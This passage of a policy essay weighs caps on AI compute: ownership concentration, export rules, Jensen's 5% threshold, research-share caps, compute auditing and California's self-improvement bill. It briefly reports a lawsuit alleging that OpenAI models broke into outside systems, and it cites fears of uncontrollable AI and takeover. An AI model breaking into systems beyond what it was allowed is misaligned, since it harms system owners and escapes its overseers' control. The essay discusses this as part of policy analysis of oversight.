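Epoch AI found that these five companies together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is much more concentrated than bank deposits were in 1994, when the top five holders had 12%. But it isn't extreme by the score that antitrust officials use for mergers, which adds up the squares of the companies' shares. The five companies contribute about 1,230, and if no other owner is bigger than Oracle, the whole industry scores under 1,400, well below the Justice Department's old threshold of 1,800. Anyone who wants an ownership cap now therefore has to argue from where the industry is heading, or from something other than ordinary competition policy.

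The totals differ if we count the chips a company uses rather than the chips it owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Both developers were reportedly interested in owning more, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI was the exception among the specialist developers. According to Epoch AI, it owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX bought the company.

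Epoch AI explains that much of Google's compute isn't available to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other services. One Epoch AI researcher guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. The same researcher thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million chips running at the end of 2025, which is probably less compute than Google owned.

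### Limits on training and on chips abroad

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, called in 2023 for governments to cap the compute that could go into training any one AI system. He feared that developers would otherwise build systems they couldn't control. This kind of cap doesn't limit how much compute a company owns, so a company with ten times the permitted amount could train ten models, or train one and rent out the rest of its chips.

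In January 2025 the US government adopted limits based on a company's total compute, but only to control where the company put it. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion rule let large cloud companies that met its security standards build data centres in much of the world without a separate export licence for each shipment. In return, a company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced AI computing power in the United States and a group of close allies, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

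Under these limits, a US company with 2 million chips had to keep at least 1 million at home. It could put up to 500,000 outside the United States and its close allies, with at most 140,000 in any one country. These caps were percentages of a company's total, but the rule also set a fixed cap for companies with a narrower kind of approval. Those companies could install the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips in a given country over two years.

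The Commerce Department wanted to keep the most capable AI systems under US and allied security rules, and to stop chips from reaching China. Those aims explain why it set a ceiling on chips abroad, but not why it chose 7%. The department's export control bureau would have enforced the limits, with the power to withdraw a company's approval.

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule containing these limits, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The department, by then under a new administration, argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries outside the favoured group.

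### Jensen's 5% threshold

Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, made a proposal much closer to the older ownership caps. In an interview with the technology publication The Information on September 17, 2026, listed on his Bridgewater profile page, he argued that the largest holders of compute should be regulated like systemically important banks. Regulators supervise these banks more closely and make them hold more capital because their failure could damage the whole financial system.

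Jensen suggested that the extra supervision could begin when a company controls more than about 5% of US or global AI compute. According to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, he expects a few AI companies to control a large part of the world's compute within the next few years, and he sees this as a dangerous concentration of economic and strategic power. The founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis had earlier predicted that two companies would own most of the world's AI compute by 2028, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

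Jensen's 5% is a trigger for closer supervision, like the spectrum screen, not a cap like the 10% limits in banking. In a Chinese account of the interview, 杨's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, he offers the number only as an example, speaking of regulating any company that owns more than a certain share, "such as 5%". He gives no basis for the figure and doesn't say which agency should supervise these companies.

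Based on figures for the end of 2025, a 5% threshold would cover all five of the largest owners, though Oracle only narrowly. It would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic if it applied to ownership. If it applied to use, the threshold would be about 800,000 chips, or 5% of those then running. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used more than 2.4 million, at least one of them exceeded that threshold. Reports of Jensen's proposal variously refer to companies that "own" and "control" compute, so it isn't clear which he means, and a law would have to specify one.

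Jensen went further, saying that a limit on how much compute one company may hold would not be unacceptable. He compared it to position limits in some financial markets. A position limit restricts how many contracts for a commodity such as wheat one trader may hold, so that nobody can buy most of the supply and force others to pay an artificial price. In the final period before delivery, the US commodities regulator generally sets the limit for the main contracts it covers at or below a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply.

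The comparison is helpful because a position limit applies to everything a trader holds, however the trader got it, so a similar cap on compute would cover organic growth as well as acquisitions. But a trader who is over the limit can sell contracts in minutes, while a company with too many chips has to sell or shut down data centres. Position limits also make exceptions for businesses that need the contracts to protect themselves from price changes, so a miller who uses wheat may get one. If a compute cap made a similar exception for companies with a real use for their chips, nearly every large owner of AI chips would qualify.

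Bridgewater has informally discussed its AI proposals with policymakers from both parties, as HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reported. The proposals include the 5% threshold, but the main one is a 35% tax on AI use. The firm admits that the rules and taxes it proposes would apply to it, but observers have pointed out that its investments could gain if AI spreads with less conflict.

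### Limits on research instead of ownership

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants to slow the most advanced AI research because it fears that AI could take over irreversibly. It isn't mainly worried about who owns the chips. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out several tentative options, including a compute cap based on what a company does with its chips.

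Under this option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers with existing models and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, or work on making AI systems more powerful. The group gives these percentages as examples and would have regulators adjust them after measuring how fast AI is improving. It would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the system seemed to work.

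A safety minimum is hard to enforce because much research is useful for both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about its research than a regulator does. The group therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then have little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research, since it would have to share any advance it had paid for with all its competitors. The group accepts that a company might keep its best models out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing how they work, which would make the experiments less useful. To reduce this problem, it suggests letting auditors approve some redactions.

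The companies could also get around the customer minimum. A company could sell access to its model to a friendly firm, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. The compute would count as serving an outside customer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' data.

The cap is a percentage of the company's own compute, not the industry's, so the same percentage allows large companies many more chips than small ones. Halden, the company from the earlier example, uses 1.9 million chips, including rented ones, and could use 95,000 for capabilities research. A competitor with 300,000 chips could use 15,000. To use one more chip for this research, Halden would have to add 20 in total, using 14 of them to serve customers and 5 for safety. A cap like this can slow the whole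 industry, but it does not directly limit concentration, and the biggest company can still have the biggest research programme.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think a compute cap is the best long-term option. It estimates that a cap set at a constant percentage would gain most of the extra time while AI systems were still relatively weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research. It would rather limit the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside experts. It offers 1% existential risk per month, averaged across three companies, as an illustration of how high even a demanding limit might have to be.

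But a risk limit depends on judgement, and the group thinks a government could misuse it to punish a company it disliked. A compute percentage that applies to every frontier company is harder to misuse this way. The FCC once preferred fixed limits too, but for the certainty they gave companies.

### How to check what a company does with its chips

Sales records, power use and visits to data centres let a regulator estimate how many chips a company owns. It is much harder to tell from outside whether those chips are serving customers or helping to train the next model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out how companies could account for their chip use.

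Each company would keep a database of every job its chips run, recording the type of chip, how long the job took, who ordered it and whether its output feeds into training. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Jobs that serve both purposes would count as capabilities work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would then check the figures.

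In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no limit, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and another 2% serves customers while also producing training data, for a total of 66%. A further 19% serves customers without producing training data, and 7% sits idle. The company would have to cut its capabilities compute by more than nine-tenths to get from 66% to the 5% in the AI Futures Project's plan. In Dean and Larsen's own illustration of a slowdown, the capabilities share falls to 20%.

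The basic method would not support an enforceable limit, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to exploit the method's gaps. With stronger auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could fall to about 6%, even if companies were trying to cheat. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than the 5% allowance. An auditor could then tell a company at 20% from one at 66%, but might not be able to tell 5% from 10%. A looser cap may therefore be easier to enforce than a strict one, at least until auditing improves.

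Dean and Larsen also worry that companies may mislabel work without anyone deciding to lie. An engineer may honestly label a project safety research even though it also improves the next model. They want each company to state specifically what it is not doing, in documents that carry legal penalties for false statements, because executives and directors would then want to check the claims themselves.

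### California's bill

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would cap the share of compute that the largest AI developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

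Becker said the law would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but didn't name them. Whoever drafts the final text will need a way to measure speed. A list based on how much compute each company owns would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic but include Oracle, which isn't known for developing leading models.

The developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the cost was being worked out, so who would pay the evaluators and how much is undecided.

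The first reports on the bill mention no starting percentage for the compute cap. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to disasters, would have much of the power over the cap's level. It would review and adjust both the cap and the waiting period every quarter, and could also require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. Before taking such a step, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

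Quarterly adjustment is much faster than changes to the older caps have been. The FCC took seven years after the digital switch to remove the UHF discount, and Congress has never changed the 10% limit on deposits. AI may well need a faster procedure, because a percentage that seems sensible in January could be too loose by June. But the agency has to justify its percentage every quarter, using only about three monthly reports.

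The bill is part of a package that also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requirements for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Bonta said he did not expect Congress to pass such legislation. His office had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that the company failed to secure models that then broke into outside systems. The bill's supporters are thus mostly responding to fears about control and safety, and the bill would not stop a company from owning half the chips in California.

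### The case for limiting ownership

Jensen is concerned about power, and a limit on research compute would not do much about it. A company with a large share of the world's chips can influence which developers get compute and what they pay. Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it through DeepMind. Google has good commercial reasons to keep such a large customer, but if that changed, Anthropic would need a lot of compute from elsewhere, and only a few companies own that much.

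An ownership cap could also prevent this kind of dependence before anyone had to prove that a company had abused it. Merger review is of limited use because the largest owners got most of their compute by buying chips and building data centres, not by taking over competitors.

How disruptive a cap would be depends on its level. At the end of 2025, a limit of 20% of world compute would have been 4 million chips, and only Google owned more than that. At a limit of 10%, or 2 million chips each, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have had a combined excess of about 5.2 million, roughly a quarter of the world's AI chips. A legislature could let them keep their chips but forbid them to add more, though other owners would then have to add a huge number of chips before each of the four fell below 10%.

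Even a strict ownership cap might not limit the largest AI developers, because they can rent compute. OpenAI could rent 5% of the world's compute from each of four owners and use 20% without owning any. This may not matter to someone who worries about the power of cloud companies, but preventing a single developer from pulling far ahead would require limits on use as well.

### Separating cloud companies from AI developers

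Some critics of concentration would regulate what owners of compute may do rather than limit how much they have. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for treating AI more like railways, telephone networks and other industries where a few firms control something everybody needs. Their remedies include structural separation, which would bar cloud companies from also developing AI models, and rules requiring them to serve all customers on fair terms.

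Separation would directly address the conflict between Google and Anthropic. If Google's cloud business had no AI laboratory, it would have no reason to favour one. Separation would also be severe, because Google designs its chips and models together and would lose some of the benefits of doing so. Amazon and Microsoft would have to reconsider their large investments in AI developers.

Requiring equal access is less drastic but harder to enforce. A cloud company could charge everyone the same price and still give its own laboratory the newest chips first, or the largest blocks of connected chips, so a regulator would have to check waiting times and technical details as well as prices. The European Union has begun to move in this general direction. On December 8, 2026, Data Governance Signal reported that the European Commission had designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the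 first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest digital platforms.

Neither remedy limits a company's size. After a separation, Google's cloud business could still own a quarter of the world's AI compute, and an official afraid to confront a company that large would have nearly as much reason to be afraid as before.

### Would a limit cost too much or protect the wrong companies?

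The most obvious objection to a cap is that AI benefits from scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, any cap that binds will make the best models worse than they would have been. But the same relationship means that each doubling of resources adds the same amount, so a company with half the compute loses only what its last doubling gained. A company at a 20% cap in 2025 would still have had 4 million chips, at least as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using combined. The loss of scale is a stronger objection to a 5% cap than to a 20% one.

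Opponents also warn that limits on American companies would help China, an argument the Commerce Department partly made when it objected to the diffusion rule. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US developers would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less valuable secrets to steal. This seems partly right, but it depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. The group would relax its own risk limit if China sped up. Jensen would hold any AI model that enters the US market to American standards, which would protect US companies at home but not abroad.

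The objection applies more to a limit on research than to one on ownership. If an ownership cap stops Google from buying another million chips, someone else in the United States can buy them, and the country's total need not fall. A cap on capabilities research, however, is meant to reduce the total.

Regulation may also protect the companies already on top. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Logging every job and paying auditors would burden small developers more than large ones. California's bill avoids much of this problem by covering only five laboratories, but that would give a sixth a reason to stay just slow enough to avoid being covered.

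An ownership cap looks safer in this respect because it restricts only the largest owners, but it would also help some incumbents against others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so a cap on ownership would restrain Google, the competitor with the most chips, while they could keep expanding as long as other cloud companies had chips to rent.

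## How a compute cap would fare under the same pressures

Suppose Congress barred any company from holding more than 5% of the AI compute in the United States, an illustrative figure taken from Jensen's trigger for closer supervision. A hard cap at that level would face most of the pressures that weakened the older caps, but much sooner, because AI compute now grows about as much in 18 months as US bank deposits have grown in the past 22 years.

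### A number far below the largest firms

Congress set the deposit limit at 10% when the largest bank held 3.7%, and the television limit at 39% when the two largest owners were already at about that level. Neither limit forced anyone to sell. By contrast, a 5% cap on shares of the world's AI chips would have put all five of the largest owners over the limit at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. To bring all five down to 5%, other owners would have had to take over more than 9 million chips, nearly half the world total. (Chip counts and shares are measured in H100 equivalents.) The five companies' shares of the chips in the United States are probably higher, because that total excludes most foreign owners.

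The television precedent therefore suggests that Congress would pick a higher number or let companies keep what they had. A freeze on the largest owners, like the one on Wells Fargo, would work much faster for AI compute than in banking. If the total number of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 100 million in less than two years, and Google's 5 million would then be only 5% of it. But the total would grow that fast only if other companies bought the chips that Google didn't. If all five companies were frozen at once, everyone else would have to go from fewer than 6 million chips to about 86 million for the total to reach 100 million. That would take about three years at the same growth rate.

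Unlike the first spectrum cap, the 5% figure isn't based on a minimum number of competitors. It implies at least 20 owners, and Jensen gave no reason to think AI needs that many.

Congress could instead do what it did for banks in 1994 and set a cap above anyone's current share. A 20% cap would be high enough if it applied to the compute a company uses rather than owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists OpenAI as the largest user among the leading developers, with about 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025, or roughly 11% of those then running.

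But BankAmerica had years of room under the deposit limit, and AI developers would have much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a deliberately simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If they split that share evenly, each would reach a 20% cap in two and a half years, so both would have good reason to fight the cap now.

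### What growth does to the cap

A fixed cap would quickly become very tight. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a cap equal to 5% of the total when it passes would equal 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. The FCC's 45-megahertz spectrum cap would have taken 32 years to tighten by as much.

The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown since 2024, but a cap depends on the whole stock of chips. If sales grow at a steady rate and few old chips are retired, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Lately it has grown a little faster. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth over a more recent 12-month period at 2.6-fold.

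| What grows | Growth in a year | A 5% fixed cap after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 2.0% | 0.80% |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 1.9% | 0.74% |
| World stock of AI chips, 2025 | 3-fold | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 1.1% | 0.24% |

Growth may be slowing, although Epoch AI's evidence for that is not statistically significant. Even if total compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the cap would fall to 3.3% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. So a fixed compute cap would need either large scheduled increases or a link to the total, which would make it a share cap.

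A share cap has the opposite problem. If a firm with 4% of the total grows 3.5-fold in a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share rises to 4 × 3.5 ÷ 2.5 = 5.6%, which puts it over the cap without buying another company. This pace is realistic. OpenAI went from using about 386,000 chips to 1.74 million during 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so its use rose from about 6% of all chips sold to nearly 9%. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

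A compute cap triggered only by acquisitions, like the deposit limit, would do almost nothing, because a company with enough money can buy chips from Nvidia instead of acquiring another company. The cap would have to cover organic growth, which lawmakers have usually been reluctant to punish.

Because total compute is growing fast, a firm over the cap could get back under it without selling anything, unlike a television owner with too many stations. If the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a firm at 5.6% that stopped adding chips would fall below 5% in about six weeks. In practice, companies commit to data centres long before they open, so the law would have to give firms time to delay or reassign those projects. But a compute cap could work mostly by slowing purchases, which does much less damage than a forced sale.

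### Keeping the total up to date

For the limit on financial liabilities, the Federal Reserve publishes an official total once a year and does not update it in between. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a firm with 4% of today's chips would appear to have 10% of last year's total. Even a three-month-old total would put the firm at 5.03%, just over the cap. When Wells Fargo bought Wachovia in 2008, the question was whether deposits had grown by 1.62% in a quarter, while compute at this rate grows by about 26% in a quarter.

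Congress would also have to decide when a chip starts to count toward the cap. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20 million chips by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. A 5% cap would be 1 million chips if it were based on chips sold, and 800,000 or 600,000 if it were based on chips running. Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI laboratory, used an estimated 996,000, just under the highest limit and well over the other two. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used about 615,000 and would exceed only the lowest.

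The estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for Meta's laboratory runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million chips, so Meta may have been above or below the 800,000-chip limit. A regulator that could demand records would have much better figures than outside researchers. But banks already filed quarterly deposit reports in a standard form in 2004, and the Federal Reserve still had to work out a new formula when Bank of America came close to the deposit limit. Firms near a compute cap would argue over delivery dates and idle chips, and because their chip counts grow so much each quarter, those arguments would often decide whether a firm was over the cap.

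### Three ways to count one developer's share

A hypothetical developer called Corran owns 2% of the country's compute, rents another 4% on long contracts and has a 30% stake in a firm that owns 3%. Its share under a cap depends on the attribution rule.

| What counts toward Corran's cap | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | 2% | 2% |
| Chips it owns or rents | 2% + 4% | 6% |
| Chips it owns or rents, and all the chips of any firm in which it has at least 20% | 2% + 4% + 3% | 9% |

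Corran could more than double its holdings under an ownership rule, but it would have nearly twice the legal limit under the last rule, whose 20% threshold comes from the old spectrum cap. The law would also need to avoid counting the same chip twice, because if Corran rents from the firm it has a stake in, its true total could be as low as 6%.

Judging by older caps, companies would quickly learn to use whatever a compute cap left out. Nexstar ran WPIX through a partner company, and AT&T leased EchoStar's frequencies while a temporary limit covered only the licences a carrier held. AI companies already have similar arrangements, even without a cap. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 chips, and part of its successor. Under an ownership rule, none of those chips would count toward Anthropic's share.

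Some data centres also have several owners. Epoch AI notes that other investors jointly own some of xAI's sites and will jointly own Meta's planned Hyperion site. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) describes growing cross-shareholdings across the industry, and partnerships that companies don't have to report to merger authorities because they are too small or too unusual. A regulator would have to sort through these arrangements before it could say who was over 5%.

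If rented chips counted only toward the customer's share, a cloud company could own every chip in the country and rent them all out. Counting them toward both the owner's and the customer's shares would prevent this, but the shares would then add up to more than 100%, as they do in television, and a 5% cap would no longer guarantee 20 separate companies.

Even a rule based on use leaves hard cases. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. OpenAI gets some of the revenue but doesn't control the chips. Counting those chips would raise OpenAI's total by about a quarter, and perhaps by as much as half.

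In one respect, though, a compute cap should be easier to apply than a television cap, under which the FCC took years to decide who controlled WPIX. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already have billing and technical records showing how much compute each customer uses. They think these records could probably also reveal whether a customer is training a leading model, although finer details would require access to the customer's code and data. So if the law capped compute use, a regulator could measure it fairly well.

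### Converting one chip into another

Megahertz and dollars of deposits are standard units, but AI chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. In Epoch AI's sales data, AMD's MI300X counts as about 1.3 and Nvidia's H20 as about 0.15.

Peak speed is a rough guide to what a chip can do, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In its data, the H20 costs about $12,000, nearly half the H100's $25,000, but has only 15% of the H100's peak speed. The H20's price may be high partly because export controls left Chinese buyers with few alternatives. But the H20 has fast memory, which is very useful for running finished models. A company's million H20s would count as only 150,000 H100s under the cap, yet they might be able to serve far more customers than 150,000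 H100s could.

This would repeat the problem of the UHF discount. Chipmakers might even design products to fit the formula, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 around US export controls based on measures of chip performance.

Regulators could limit the problem by publishing conversion ratios and updating them. Dean and Larsen already want companies to publish the ratios they use when reporting their research compute. The updates would have to be frequent because the chips in use change quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that a newer chip, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%. If updates took as long as the removal of the UHF discount, the table would omit nearly every chip in use.

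Electricity would be easier to meter, but chips do more computation with the same power each year. OpenAI's data centres used about three times as much power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, while its compute grew about 4.5-fold, by Epoch AI's estimates. A cap in megawatts would therefore let a company with the newest chips hold much more compute than a rival with older ones.

### Compute outside the country

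The biggest weakness of a national compute cap is probably that a developer could train a model in another country, such as Norway, and offer it in Denver the next day. The three older caps offer little guidance on this problem. Television stations and mobile licences in Denver serve Denver, so a carrier could not get around the old spectrum cap by buying frequencies in Norway.

Heim and colleagues warned that AI work might move to countries with looser oversight. Congress could respond by counting a company's chips worldwide against the US total, but this would be harsh on a firm with mostly foreign customers and would require the regulator to check data centres abroad. It could also compare a company's worldwide holdings with the world total, if foreign governments and companies supplied the figures. Or it could limit how much of its compute a company may put overseas, as the withdrawn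 AI Diffusion rule did, though for different reasons.

Nobody has yet published the figures that a national cap would need. Epoch AI's data on chip ownership doesn't track which countries the chips are in, and its figures for China leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling adds some uncertainty. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite export controls. For a company that needs millions of chips, though, smuggling is a much less practical way around a cap than building openly in another country.

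### How chips differ from licences

The FCC knows who holds spectrum because it hands it out. No government does the same for AI chips, but a regulator could find most of them by asking a few sellers. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. The OECD found that many stages of production have only a few suppliers. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department's export control bureau track sales of US chips, which would give the government much of the information it needed.

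A regulator might enforce the cap at the point of sale by barring chipmakers from supplying a company above 5%. This would resemble the FCC's power to refuse a licence, and it would cover organic growth without requiring a merger application. It could also cover the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, because other companies help make them. Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

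The regulator would have to match sales records against data centres and cloud bills, because chipmakers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, and a buyer can later resell the chips, move them or rent them out. This would take a lot of work, but the largest sites are hard to hide because of their size and power use.

Chips also lose their value much faster than licences do. A carrier that left spectrum idle for ten years still had all of it, whereas a company that bought 5% of the country's compute and then stopped buying would have 0.8% after two years. The FCC originally feared that a large firm would buy up capacity to keep it from rivals, and this is therefore less of a concern for chips. A company could still hurt its competitors this way during a shortage, and the OECD notes that demand has often exceeded supply. But the company would have to keep buying, while chipmakers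 would have a strong incentive to produce more.

### Exceptions in an emergency

A compute cap probably doesn't need an exception as broad as the one for failing banks. When a bank fails, its depositors need their money at once, and regulators usually want a single buyer who can reopen the branches the next business day. If a cloud company fails, its creditors can sell the chips to dozens of buyers, though customers might need time to move their work.

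National security is a more likely reason for exceptions. The Federal Reserve left pandemic loans out of Wells Fargo's asset cap. A government that wanted a powerful model for defence, or feared falling behind China, could just as easily leave the relevant chips out of a compute cap. Most of the largest companies could offer to do some government work, so the exception might cover all of them. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting how many chips the exception covered and for how long.

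### Who should be able to change the number

| Who controls the number | Earlier example | How long it lasted | Likely problem for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress fixes it in statute | 10% deposit limit | 32 years so far | Definitions go out of date while Congress does nothing |
| An agency may adjust it | Spectrum cap | About eight years | New leadership can loosen or repeal it |
| Congress directs an agency to set it | 39% television limit | 22 years, until the FCC voted for repeal | Courts may have to decide whether the agency can change it |
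| It only triggers review | Spectrum screen | 22 years so far | Most growth in compute involves no deal to review |

Putting a cap in a statute helps it last, but doesn't protect it when the affected firms want it gone and hardly anyone else is paying attention. Regulators who wanted to help the largest banks in 2008 couldn't change the 10% deposit limit, so they had to rely on exceptions and gaps in the law. That seems to support the idea that a number in a statute lasts longest. But few banks had a reason to attack that limit for years, and many states abolished deposit caps that were also in statutes.

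The television repeal is harder to classify, because the two sides in court disagree about whether Congress ever fixed the number. Tom DeLay wrote that he had negotiated the 39% figure as House majority leader and that agencies cannot "defy or modify laws enacted by Congress", according to Johnson (2026), in *FCC Removes Key Limit On Media Ownership*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, also doubted that the FCC could repeal the cap by itself.

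If the FCC loses, the television cap will be another statutory limit that survived a hostile agency. If it wins, the case will show that Congress should impose a limit directly on companies rather than order an agency to adopt one. For compute, Congress could write that no company may hold more than a given share and that no agency may raise that limit. This wording takes no extra work to draft, though it might make the bill harder to pass.

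Capping compute at a fixed amount would be dangerous even if only Congress could change the cap. After two years, that amount would be 0.8% of total compute, and the cap would either cripple the industry or go unenforced, while Congress would be slow to revise it. A statutory cap set as a share of the total could last longer. An agency would still have to update the total and the chip ratios every few months, and it could use that power to weaken the cap, much as the FCC did when it restored the UHF discount. The law could require the agency to publish its calculations and let outsiders challenge them.

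Letting outsiders enforce a compute cap may matter as much as who sets the limit, since outsiders, not the FCC, held up Nexstar's merger. If only one agency can enforce the cap, companies need to persuade only that agency. Rivals would be useful enforcers until they wanted to grow past the cap themselves, as many television affiliates eventually did.

An adjustable cap would suit the pace of AI better than a fixed one, which makes the quarterly reviews in California's bill attractive. But officials could also loosen the cap every quarter, and a new administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule after only four months.

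The spectrum screen has lasted because it is flexible, and a compute trigger would probably be easy to keep for the same reason. But the FCC can review a carrier's holdings because the carrier has to apply for licences, while a company does not need to apply to a competition regulator to build a data centre. A useful trigger would therefore have to start continuous supervision, as Jensen suggests, or require permission for further growth.

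### Why a cap that erodes may still be worth having

A compute cap would probably weaken within a few years, through exceptions, rented chips or data centres abroad. That alone isn't a good reason to reject it. Television took two decades to produce an owner as large as Nexstar, while radio consolidated within a few years of losing its national limits.

A delay of only two years could matter a lot in AI. A firm whose compute grew 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold would go from 5% of the total to 9.8% in two years. If the cap held, the firm would stay at 5%, and other companies could buy the chips it would have bought. The government would also have two more years to write better rules. The extra time would be especially valuable if a company was close to using AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up. The Institute for Progress lists such concentrated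 power among the risks of automated research, though it calls these risks speculative.

The benefits would also fade faster than they did in the older industries. When the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, at least 60% of it is less than a year old, so a company with enough money could regain most of its lost share within a year or two of a cap's repeal. Bank mergers and combined newsrooms are much harder to undo, so caps that delayed them had longer-lasting effects. But the same turnover would make a compute cap fairly easy to bring back. A later Congress could restrict new purchases and let the largest companies' shares fall without breaking up any of them.

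Whether a cap weakens for every company or just one may matter more than how quickly it weakens. The UHF discount helped any broadcaster that bought UHF stations, but the 2026 waiver helped Nexstar while the 39% limit still applied to its competitors. If a compute cap were waived for one politically connected company but still applied to its rivals, it could produce more concentration than having no cap at all. Anyone who expects a cap to weaken should probably accept a higher cap in exchange for a ban on waivers for single companies.
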